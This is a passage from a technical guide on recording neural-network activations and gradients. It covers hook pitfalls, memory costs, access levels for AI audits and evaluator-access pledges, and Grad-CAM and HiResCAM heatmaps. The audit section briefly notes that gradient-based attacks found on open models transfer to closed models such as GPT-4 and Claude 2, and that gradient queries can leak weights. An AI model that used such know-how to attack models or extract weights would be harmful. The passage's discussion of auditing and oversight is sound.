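This gives g = (2, −1, 4) and a = (3, 1, 0). Flax, a neural-network library for JAX, provides `sow` to store an intermediate value and `perturb` to add the zero argument.

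In TensorFlow, the user builds a second model that shares the original model's weights and returns both the layer's output and the final output. A `GradientTape` records the operations inside its block and then computes the gradient of the final output with respect to the layer's output.

```python
both = tf.keras.Model(
    model.inputs, [model.get_layer("hidden").output, model.output])
with tf.GradientTape() as tape:
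    a, logits = both(x, training=False)
    score = logits[:, 0]
g = tape.gradient(score, a)
```

The tape tracks trainable weights automatically. If the weights are frozen, the user has to call `tape.watch(x)` first, for the same reason that a frozen PyTorch model needs an input that requires a gradient. Many Keras classifiers apply softmax inside their last layer, so `model.output` contains probabilities. To get logit gradients, the user has to remove that softmax before running the code.

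### Libraries that attach the hooks

Captum is a library of attribution methods for PyTorch. Its layer methods take a model, a module and a target class. They attach a forward hook to the module, run the model, differentiate the target class's score with respect to the captured output and remove the hook. `LayerActivation` returns the activations and `LayerGradientXActivation` returns gradient times activation. Captum works with almost any PyTorch model, but the user still has to know what the chosen module outputs.

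TransformerLens is specific to language models. Its original `HookedTransformer` class rebuilds a model with extra modules that serve only as places to attach hooks, so quantities such as attention weights have names and are easy to reach. `run_with_cache` returns the model's output and a dictionary of activations. It can also run the backward pass, but only from the model's output, which must then be the loss. To backpropagate from a logit difference, the user attaches backward hooks and calls `backward()` separately.

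By default, `HookedTransformer` also simplifies the weights when it loads a model, for instance by merging a normalisation's scaling factors into the next layer. Predictions stay the same up to rounding, but internal activations can differ from the original model's, so a recording is not directly comparable with one from plain hooks unless the user turns the simplifications off. The library's newer `TransformerBridge` wraps an existing implementation of the model instead of rebuilding it.

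With nnsight, the user writes ordinary code inside a `with model.trace(...)` block and refers to a module's output as if it were already available. The library runs that code when the forward pass reaches the module and keeps any value marked with `.save()`. In recent versions, the user accesses gradients inside a second block that runs the backward pass. This design makes it easy to change an activation and record the effects in the same run.

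Smaller tools often record less. The Kempner Institute's `ActivationStore` captures only outputs from the forward pass and detaches the copies from the computation graph. According to its guide, users who need gradients should extend the class or use PyTorch's hooks directly. These libraries' interfaces change between releases, so anyone publishing a recording should give the library and PyTorch versions.

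### How much memory a recording takes

The size of a recording is the number of prompts times the number of tokens, times the layer's width, times the bytes per number. For 16 prompts of 4,096 tokens, a width of 4,096 and four bytes per number, one layer takes

16 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 4 = 1,073,741,824 bytes,

or about 1.07 GB. Keeping the gradient as well doubles the total.

| Recording | Activations only | With gradients |
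|---|---|---|
| One layer, one prompt | 67 MB | 134 MB |
| One layer, 16 prompts | 1.07 GB | 2.15 GB |
| 32 layers, 16 prompts | 34 GB | 69 GB |
| 32 layers, 2,048 prompts | 4.4 TB | 8.8 TB |
| One layer, 2,048 prompts, last token only | 34 MB | 67 MB |

Explaining a single prediction therefore takes little memory, since even recording all 32 layers with gradients takes only 4.3 GB. Large collections of prompts need far more. The Kempner Institute works through the same example and estimates 256 GB for 32 layers and about 2,000 prompts, but its own figure of 1 GB per layer and batch implies more than 4 TB.

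Its practical advice is still sound. It recommends starting with at most three to five layers from the beginning, middle and end of the network, and keeping only the final token when the question concerns the next prediction. In this example, keeping only that token makes the recording 4,096 times smaller. Using two bytes per number instead of four cuts the size in half.

Other quantities can be much larger than the residual stream. An MLP usually has about four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has dimensions. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the prompt's length, because each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens. With 32 heads, a prompt of 4,096 tokens produces 32 × 4,096 × 4,096 weights per layer, or 2.1 GB at four bytes each.

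These figures cover only the copies. Recording gradients also requires memory on the graphics card for the values the framework saves for the backward pass. Moving each copy to ordinary memory inside the hook frees space on the card but pauses the model during the transfer. For recording activations alone, the Kempner Institute suggests allowing about one and a half times the normal running time.

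### Faults that give no error

#### Missing gradients

A `None` or missing entry means that no gradient reached the recording point, while an array of zeros means that PyTorch computed a gradient and it was zero. The zero for unit 3 behind the ReLU is a correctly computed gradient. Another check is possible in language models, where the gradient of a logit at one position should be exactly zero at all later positions, because the model cannot use later tokens to make that prediction. At the output of the last layer, only the logit's own position should have a non-zero gradient.

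A forward hook can also accidentally block gradients. If it returns anything other than `None`, PyTorch uses the returned value in place of the module's output. For example, the hook `lambda m, i, o: record.setdefault("relu", o.detach())` returns the detached tensor, because `setdefault` returns the stored value. The prediction doesn't change and the backward pass still runs, but it stops at that tensor, so every earlier layer gets no gradient. On a second input, `setdefault` returns the tensor saved from the first, so the model computes its prediction from the wrong activation.

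Modules with unusual outputs can also produce empty recordings. Some return a tuple, whose first item is normally the activation. The Kempner Institute's tool handles tuples, but if a module returns a dictionary or a more complicated structure, the tool records nothing and keeps running. The guide recommends checking after the first run that every layer has an entry.

#### In-place operations

Image classifiers often use an in-place ReLU, which overwrites its input to save memory. If a hook records the output of the example's first layer, (3, 1, −1), without calling `clone()`, an in-place ReLU then changes the recorded values to (3, 1, 0), because the recording and the network share memory. Calling `.cpu()` copies the output if it is on a graphics card but not if it is already in ordinary memory, so the same code may record the right values on a machine that uses a graphics card and the wrong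 ones on a machine that doesn't.

PyTorch protects its own gradient calculation from in-place changes, but this protection does not cover values a user has recorded. Each tensor has a counter that goes up with every in-place change, and the backward pass stops with an error if a value it needs has changed since the forward pass saved it.

An in-place change can make the recorded gradient and activation refer to different values of the same tensor. According to PyTorch, a tensor hook attached before the change receives the gradient with respect to the old value. In the example, the old value is (3, 1, −1) and its gradient is (2, −1, 0). Someone who thinks the recording shows the ReLU's output would expect (2, −1, 4), the gradient with respect to that output. Full module hooks don't allow in-place changes to a module's inputs or outputs. In the forum case with the uncalled hook, PyTorch had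 warned about such a change by an in-place ReLU in another model, SqueezeNet. Replacing in-place ReLUs with ordinary ones before recording avoids these problems and doesn't change the predictions.

#### Leftover hooks

A hook stays on its module until someone removes it. If an error interrupts the program before then, or the user runs a notebook cell twice, later passes still call the old hook. The symptoms are duplicate entries, rising memory use and slower runs. A leftover hook that only copies values wastes resources, but one that changes activations also corrupts every later prediction. It helps to remove hooks in a `finally` clause, then rerun the model and confirm that the logits equal those from before any hooks were attached.

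PyTorch's DebugMode can help locate a discrepancy between a run with hooks and a run without them. It can attach a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the numbers, to the inputs and outputs of operations. Comparing the hashes shows where the two runs first differ.

#### Recomputed layers

Training programs often save memory through activation checkpointing, which discards some activations during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. The recomputation can run the forward hooks again, adding a duplicate entry to a list or overwriting a dictionary entry partway through the backward pass. Some forms of checkpointing also run the first computation without gradients, so the output can't take a gradient hook at that point. It is simplest to turn checkpointing off for the recording.

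#### Compiled, fused and divided models

`torch.compile` translates a PyTorch model into faster code. Constable (2023), in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, explains that hooks should work if the user attaches them before compiling and does not change them afterwards. By default, the compiled program does not check whether hooks have changed, so it can ignore a hook added later, leaving the recording empty. The Kempner Institute tells its users that forward hooks still run in compiled models, which fits Constable's account only if the hooks were attached before compiling.

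A compiled model also calculates the gradients for several consecutive layers together and runs the backward hooks for those layers afterwards. This doesn't matter for a hook that copies a value, but a program that relies on the hooks running layer by layer may fail.

The most reliable solution is to record from the uncompiled model. For studying the compiled version, setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards=False` makes PyTorch check for changed hooks, which slows it somewhat. Another option, from a reply in the forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, is to mark the hook function with `@torch._dynamo.disable` so that it runs as ordinary Python.

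Hooks can't capture the intermediate values inside fused layers, which combine several steps in one operation. For example, fast implementations of attention typically never store the full table of attention weights, though most libraries have a slower version that does. When a program divides a model among several graphics cards, each hook may capture only the part of the layer's output on its own card, and the recorded array is then smaller than the layer's documented width. Closed models and many inference servers don't allow hooks.

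#### Low precision

Large models often run in 16-bit formats. The smallest positive number in float16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and any gradient less than half that size becomes zero. Many exact zeros in the recorded gradients of a network without ReLUs suggest this problem. Gradients scale in proportion to the value that starts the backward pass, so one can multiply the logit by 1,024 before calling `backward()`, convert the recorded gradient to 32 bits and divide it by 1,024. Too large a factor makes gradients overflow, since float16 can't hold numbers above 65,504.

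The other common format, bfloat16, covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two to three significant digits. Rounding a value to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4 per cent. The percentage error can be much larger in sums where large positive and negative contributions cancel, such as the total of gradient times activation. NumPy has no bfloat16 type, so saving to its file format fails unless the user first converts the values. Converting them after the recording does not restore the lost digits.

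### Checking the gradient with a small change

One test can find many of these faults at once. It changes one activation slightly, reruns the forward pass and divides the change in the logit by the change in the activation. The result should be close to the recorded gradient. In the three-unit network, raising a₁ from 3 to 3.01 raises y from 5 to 5.02, and 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, which matches the gradient.

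A forward hook can make the change, since PyTorch uses whatever the hook returns.

```python
def nudge(module, args, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[0, 0] += 0.01
    return output

handle = model[1].register_forward_hook(nudge)
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        raised = model(x)[0, 0].item()
finally:
    handle.remove()

print((raised - logits[0, 0].item()) / 0.01)    # about 2
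```

Testing several units helps catch a hook that records from the wrong side of the ReLU. Units 1 and 2 have the same gradient on both sides, so testing them can't reveal this error. The test gives a slope of 4 for unit 3, so a recorded gradient of 0 would show that the hook had captured the gradient at the ReLU's input instead of its output.

The step has to be small enough that the output changes roughly in proportion to it. If halving the step changes the ratio noticeably, the step has probably crossed a point where a later ReLU switches on or off, or the function is strongly curved. But rounding can distort or erase a very small step. In bfloat16, the closest value to 3.01 is 3.015625, so the test in the example gives a slope of 3.125 instead of 2. Running the check in 32-bit or 64-bit precision avoids this.

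Testing each unit in a layer of thousands would take too long, so one can instead change them all together along a random direction u. For a small step h, the score should change by h × Σ gᵢuᵢ. In the example, raising all three activations by 0.01 should raise y by 0.01 × (2 − 1 + 4) = 0.05, and it does. Errors in different units could cancel along one direction, so it is better to try a few directions.

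## What access to the model the recording requires

A hook runs in the same program as the model, so attaching one requires control of that program or permission from whoever controls it. Most users of a closed language model have neither. They reach it through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns an answer. They can learn a great deal about how the model behaves by sending enough prompts, but they can't work out its layer gradients.

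The three-unit network and its rescaled version give the same output for every input, but unit 1's activation and gradient differ between them, so no number of queries could reveal which values are correct.

### What each level of access permits

| Access | What the user gets | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The generated answer | Change the prompt and see whether the answer changes |
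| Output probabilities | Scores for some or all candidate tokens | Measure how far a change in the prompt shifts the model's preference |
| Activations during inference | The values at chosen layers | See which units responded, and train classifiers on the values |
| Gradients | The result of a backward pass from a chosen score | Compute layer gradients, gradient times activation and the heatmaps that use them |
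| Full weights and code | The whole model | All of the above, plus change the backward pass, retrain the model and check what each module computes |

A user who gets only text can also ask the model to explain its answer, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites evidence that such explanations tend not to match the model's actual reasoning.

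An API that returns the log-probabilities of two tokens lets a user calculate their logit difference, which is the usual starting score for a backward pass. The API does not provide the backward pass, but the user could still delete each word of the prompt in turn and measure how the score changes, using one query per word.

A user can estimate an image classifier's input gradient through repeated queries, slightly changing a different pixel value each time and noting the change in the score. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so this takes 150,528 extra queries, compared with a single backward pass. Casper and colleagues note that some black-box attacks on AI systems estimate gradients in this inefficient way. The method doesn't carry over directly to prompts, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount.

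Read access to activations is enough to apply an already fitted Jacobian lens. If the user can also change activations, the small-change test from the previous section can estimate a layer gradient one entry at a time. For a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, this takes 4,096 extra forward passes per token position, and rounding in a 16-bit model may make many of the estimates inaccurate.

Discussions of audits usually divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. As Casper and colleagues use the terms, black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, while white-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Grey-box access is anything in between, which can mean output probabilities alone or activations as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as full activations, weights and architecture. It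 doesn't list gradients, but anyone with the weights and architecture can compute them. An audit described only as "grey-box" may or may not have involved a recording, so readers need to know which quantities the auditors could access.

### Why an inference server has no gradient to send

An ordinary API returns tokens and perhaps some probabilities. The server behind it usually computes no layer gradients, because inference servers run the model with gradient tracking off and so keep no computation graph. The operator uses the memory this saves to answer more users at once.

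Caching on such servers is a further obstacle. To avoid repeating work, the server stores the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens, known as the key-value cache, and processes only the newest token at each step. It stores these vectors without the computation graph that produced them. Even if someone enabled gradients for the latest step, the backward pass would stop at the cache and never reach the computations that processed the prompt.

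Anyone with the weights can make the recording afterwards by saving the prompt and answer and running them again with gradients on. Once the text is fixed, a transformer can compute its predictions for every position in one forward pass. The rerun may differ slightly from the original because many servers use compressed weights or faster arithmetic, so it is worth comparing the two runs' token probabilities before treating the recording as an explanation of the original answer.

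A fine-tuning API comes closer to giving the required access, since the company's servers run backward passes to adjust the weights. But the customer gets back the adjusted model, not the gradients. The gradients computed are also those of a training loss with respect to the weights, while most explanations need the gradient of a chosen score with respect to the activations.

### Where a recording is possible

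Open-weight models are the simplest option, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and attach hooks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models, while Google DeepMind and xAI had published only those of less capable models. The institute listed a fine-tuning API for OpenAI and, for Anthropic, employee-level access for one outside researcher.

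Hardware is the main limit. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB of memory before the framework saves anything for the backward pass. A recording from downloaded weights also may not apply to a company's hosted version of the model, which could use different weights or add instructions and filters.

Researchers without that hardware can send their code to a machine that has it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts open-weight models and works with nnsight, the library whose `trace` block the previous section described. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a design in which nnsight turns the user's code into a graph of requested operations and sends it to NDIF. NDIF runs the graph on its copy of the model, across several graphics cards if necessary, and stores the results for the user to collect. The user only has to add `remote=True` to the code. The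 system supports backward passes, so the results can include layer gradients.

The user has to trust that NDIF ran the stated model correctly. Because the weights are public, a second laboratory can repeat the run elsewhere, and a user can first try the same code locally on a small model. This form of remote execution does not provide access to models whose owners keep the weights private.

If a model's weights aren't public, its developer can still make the recording. This avoids the technical obstacles, but outsiders can't check which version of the model the developer used, which score it differentiated, or how many prompts it tried before choosing the published picture. Publishing the code helps outsiders check only the score.

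#### Secure access for outsiders

Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. In one variant, the auditors write and test their code on a mock model and mock data, then submit it to run on the real ones. For a recording, the mock model would need the same module names and output shapes as the real one, or the hooks would fail.

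Keeping the weights on the server isn't enough to protect them, because the results can reveal them. In the three-unit network, the layer gradient (2, −1, 4) is the list of coefficients in the output formula. In a standard transformer, the gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final normalised vector is that token's row of the unembedding matrix, so one such request for each token in the vocabulary would reveal the whole matrix. Casper and colleagues warn of a similar problem with products of weights and activations, and suggest a process in which developers can object to particular requests and someone settles the dispute.

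Secure enclaves, a type of specialised hardware, may help when the developer and the evaluator both have secrets to protect. As MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains, an enclave guarantees a cloud customer that the provider can neither read the data in memory nor substitute different code. An evaluation in which neither side sees the other's secrets needs these guarantees to hold between two users of the same machine. That is manageable if both agree on open-source code for the enclave to run, but it fails when each side has to contribute secret code. A gradient recording can easily require both sides to do so, with the developer supplying the model's code and the evaluator supplying private prompts and analysis.

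*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do. A developer who learns the test prompts can adjust the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying fault.

The older alternative is for auditors to work at the developer's site. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. The auditors could attach ordinary hooks to the model without a special API. The public would still have to rely on the auditors' word and on whatever the developer let them publish.

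#### An open model as a stand-in

When none of these routes is available, researchers sometimes study an open model and apply the findings to a closed one. The best evidence for this approach comes from attacks. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using gradients from an open model, then applied them unchanged to the closed models.

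Attacks that transfer from an open model to a closed one are only limited evidence that explanations transfer too. An attack can be tested by running it on the closed model, but a claim that a certain layer or unit drove an answer can't be tested that way, and the closed model may not have a corresponding unit. A hypothesis about the input can carry over. If gradients in the open model suggest that one sentence of the prompt decided the answer, anyone can delete that sentence, query the closed model, and see whether its answer changes. If it does, the sentence mattered to both models, though they may have processed it differently.

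### Whether auditors should have internal access

An AI audit is a structured examination of a system's risks, often by outsiders. As far as was publicly known at the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading models had been black-box, meaning that auditors could only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too weak because there are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors find only the failures they think to look for. Auditors also can't examine the model separately from the filters around it, and when they find a fault, they learn little about its cause.

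The best-supported argument for access to gradients is that they make the search for attacks much more effective than unguided trial and error, because they show which changes to an input would move the model towards a failure. The advantage is smaller in language models because text is discrete, and some black-box attacks are competitive with gradient-based ones. Even there, gradient methods find unintelligible strings that a person would be very unlikely to try. Anyone can confirm that an attack works by running it on the model.

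The argument from interpretability is more speculative. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to conservative or liberal users. The auditor can find examples of pandering by querying the model, but finding none proves little. If a classifier couldn't identify a user's politics from the model's internal representations, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. But a classifier can also fail because it is too simple or is applied to the wrong layer. Success doesn't prove much either, since a model may represent a user's politics without acting on them. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

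*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and examines where stronger access is needed. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks and directly measure how the system behaves in practice. These are good reasons to require them in every audit, but querying a model can't establish what inside it produced a prediction.

Developers worry first about security and trade secrets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that even log-probabilities can reveal a model's internal width. Each list of logits is a fixed matrix times a vector of that width, so the number of linearly independent lists can't exceed the width. Evaluators who work with several companies might also carry know-how from one to another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s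 call for independent reviews* reports that safeguards under discussion include having employees watch embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from serving at two companies at once.

The other concern is the cost of having staff build the safeguards and supervise the visitors. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison. Casper and colleagues add that employees may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than visitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They also suspect that companies resist deeper audits because these could expose poor performance or careless risk management.

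### Rules and commitments in 2025 and 2026

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but, according to Charnock and colleagues, doesn't specify what this means in practice. An evaluator's access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as corresponding to their own three levels of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, respectively. Only white-box access, the highest level, includes full access to gradients, and they consider it suitable for models with step-changes in capability. They expect the standards to change.

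In practice, access depends on the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* described grey- and white-box access in January 2026 as "currently highly limited".

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give "employee-like access" to a team of embedded third-party evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever other companies did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have desks, company computers and permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would adopt the idea too.

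The pledge defines access by comparison with staff access and doesn't list quantities such as activations or gradients. Whether it covers a recording therefore depends on which staff are chosen for comparison. An interpretability team's permissions would presumably include gradients, but those of a team that reviews transcripts might not.

At the end of that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That wording leaves open how deep the evaluator's access would be. When Anthropic named Faculty, part of Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, it said the details of access were still being worked out, according to Reuters.

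OpenAI's terms of 16 November, which Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are more specific. Depending on the evaluation, four outside organisations can receive model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), source code, training data and other internal resources. Recording gradients requires the checkpoints and source code, and the assessor must be able to run its own code on them. But access to a checkpoint can be much more limited. The terms for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mention "sampling relevant checkpoints", which an assessor can do while seeing only the generated text.

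Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the arrangement closest to this kind of recording. It will use its own platform to analyse model internals, and IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* reports that its access includes internal signals during training. Those signals could well be activations or gradients, but the published description doesn't specify.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that outside researchers think the four agreements fall far short of employee-like access. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports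 that OpenAI can withhold information from another assessor, Apollo Research, on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI could plausibly refuse a request for layer gradients on all three grounds.

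## Heatmaps for image models from activations and gradients

A heatmap for an image model scores every region of a picture and shows the scores as colours laid over it. The simplest kind uses only the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Grad-CAM, which came later, combines activations and gradients from one layer inside the network.

### The input-gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues justified the input-gradient map, which they called a "saliency map", by analogy with a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel affects the score. Near a given image, the gradient acts as those weights. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value, and averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored copies of the image.

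They also entered the maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, which requires a box around the object as well as its class. They used the pixels with the largest gradients as a sample of the object's colours and those with the smallest as a sample of the background, and a segmentation program then found the object's outline. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4 per cent of the images. The winner failed on 29.9 per cent but, unlike this method, had been trained on boxes.

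The maps therefore contain information about where the object is, but they are hard to read. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes them as noisy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) notes that pixel-level gradient maps for different classes look nearly identical, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map highlights both animals whichever one the user asks about.

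### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) records activations and gradients at a late convolutional layer. Each channel in that layer produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, which tends to respond to a larger pattern such as part of an object. The grid's cells still roughly follow the layout of the image.

1. Run the forward pass and record the feature maps. Aᵏ is the map of channel k, and Aᵏᵢⱼ is its value in row i and column j.
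2. Run the backward pass from the logit y of the chosen class and record the gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ of every cell.
3. Average the gradients of each channel over its Z cells to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace negative values with zero: L = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the image, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and lay it over the picture.

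For example, suppose a layer has two channels, each with a map of two rows and two columns. The first map is [[4, 0], [0, 0]], so its pattern appears at the top left. The second is [[0, 0], [0, 2]], so its pattern appears at the bottom right. If the weights are 0.5 and −1, the weighted maps are [[2, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, −2]]. Their sum is [[2, 0], [0, −2]], and replacing the negative value with zero gives [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. The heatmap therefore highlights the top left quarter of the image.

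The recorder function from the hook example supplies everything this needs. Attached to `layer4`, the last convolutional stage of a standard ResNet, it gives:

```python
a = record["layer4"]["activation"][0]    # channels, rows, columns
g = record["layer4"]["gradient"][0]

weights = g.mean(dim=(1, 2), keepdim=True)
grad_cam = (weights * a).sum(dim=0).relu()

heatmap = torch.nn.functional.interpolate(
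    grad_cam[None, None], size=(224, 224), mode="bilinear")[0, 0]
```

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. They also reverse the sign of the gradients to map the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class, and they call this map a counterfactual explanation. In the example, the map is [[0, 0], [0, 2]].

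#### What the rescaling removes

Rescaling gives nearly every heatmap a bright spot, however weak the evidence. Suppose the network in the example computes its logit as twice the average of the first map minus four times the average of the second. This produces the weights 0.5 and −1, and the logit is 2 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. The evidence for and against the class cancels out, but the top left quarter of the heatmap is as bright as it would be in a confident prediction.

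Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" one of about 10⁻¹⁶. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still picked out the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is fair if the aim is to find the cat. When explaining a prediction, however, a convincing map for a class is no evidence that the network favoured that class. It helps to print the class's logit or probability beside the map, along with the map's highest value before rescaling.

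### What averaging hides

Step 3 assumes that a pattern has the same effect on the score wherever it appears. Suppose a single channel has the activation map [[4, 0], [0, 4]] and the gradients [[1, 0], [0, −1]]. The pattern raises the score at the top left and lowers it at the bottom right. The gradients average to zero, so the channel's weight is zero and Grad-CAM produces a blank heatmap.

If the second gradient is −0.5 instead of −1, the average is 0.125 and the map becomes [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]]. Both corners are equally bright, although one of them counts against the class. With a blank map, the user could at least see that something was wrong.

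Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

L = Σ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ, summed over the channels k,

where ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. This is gradient times activation, summed at each position. For the first set of gradients it gives [[4, 0], [0, −4]], which keeps the difference between the corners. In the code above, the change is one line, `(g * a).sum(dim=0)`, with the ReLU added only for display.

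#### When the elementwise map is exact

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The logit is then a weighted sum of all the cells plus a bias, and the gradient of each cell is its weight. Each cell of the HiResCAM map is the amount that position added to the logit, and the map sums to the logit minus the bias. Neither method has this guarantee if several fully connected layers follow, as in the older VGG networks, or if the user records at an earlier layer.

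Many networks, including ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet, average each feature map into one number before the final layer. Every cell in a channel then has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. Both also match CAM, the earlier method that Grad-CAM generalises, which uses the final layer's weights directly. For a standard ResNet, the difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM matters only at earlier layers.

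To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that the networks no longer averaged their maps. Using photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2012 collection, they measured the distance between each explanation and the locations the model used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for all 20 classes, while Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. The zeros follow from the proof, since the HiResCAM map served as the correct answer, but Grad-CAM's distances show that its averaging alters real heatmaps.

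In their study of human perception, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps without knowing which method had made which. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71 per cent of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger, and 14 per cent the HiResCAM one. The Grad-CAM maps were less accurate, although they looked more attractive. In chest scans the difference could mislead a doctor, since for two lung abnormalities Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

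LayerCAM multiplies activations by gradients cell by cell, like HiResCAM, but discards negative gradients first. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted one. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM don't use gradients. Ablation-CAM zeroes one channel at a time and uses the drop in the score as the channel's weight, while Score-CAM uses each channel's map as a mask on the image and records the resulting score. Both need a forward pass for every channel, which can mean hundreds or thousands of passes per image.

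### The original tests of Grad-CAM

The 2016 tests that established Grad-CAM used three widely available pretrained networks, VGG-16, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. In the main test, Selvaraju and colleagues had VGG-16 classify the ImageNet validation images, kept the cells above 15 per cent of each heatmap's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. They counted an answer as wrong if either the class or the box was wrong.

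| Method | Wrong class or box | Wrong class | Correct box among correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient map | 61.1% | 30.4% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 30.4% | 62% |
| CAM | 57.2% | 33.4% | 64% |

The last column follows from the other two. Grad-CAM clearly beat the input-gradient map. CAM's boxes were slightly better than Grad-CAM's when the class was right, and Grad-CAM beat CAM overall only because CAM needs a modified and retrained network, which classified the images less accurately. Grad-CAM had the practical advantage of working on the existing network.

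A second test, the pointing game, checks whether the brightest point of a map falls on the named object. Selvaraju and colleagues made it harder by including the network's five most likely classes and requiring the method to reject those not in the picture. Grad-CAM was right in 70.6 per cent of cases and a competing method, c-MWP, in 60.3 per cent.

Localisation is a questionable measure of an explanation, as Draelos and Carin argue. A network may recognise a train by its tracks, and an accurate heatmap would then highlight the tracks instead of the train. In their experiment, Grad-CAM overlapped the objects slightly more than HiResCAM did (31.8 against 29.1 per cent on the modified ResNet), even though HiResCAM was exact for that network.

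An experiment in the Grad-CAM paper illustrates the same point. When Selvaraju and colleagues took the absolute value of every gradient, the localisation error fell slightly, from 59.7 to 58.2 per cent on single crops. But this change counts evidence against a class as evidence for it. In the first worked example, the weight −1 would become 1 and the heatmap would highlight the bottom right corner. As they note, most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so this mistake seldom raises the measured error. Removing the final ReLU, by contrast, raised the error to 75.0 per cent.

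#### The human studies

The two human studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a sharper picture from guided backpropagation, a method that alters the backward pass at each ReLU. In the first, 43 workers saw pictures made from photographs with two objects and said which object each picture represented. They were right 61.2 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4 per cent with guided backpropagation alone. The improvement is large, but the final accuracy is modest because guessing between two options would give 50 per cent.

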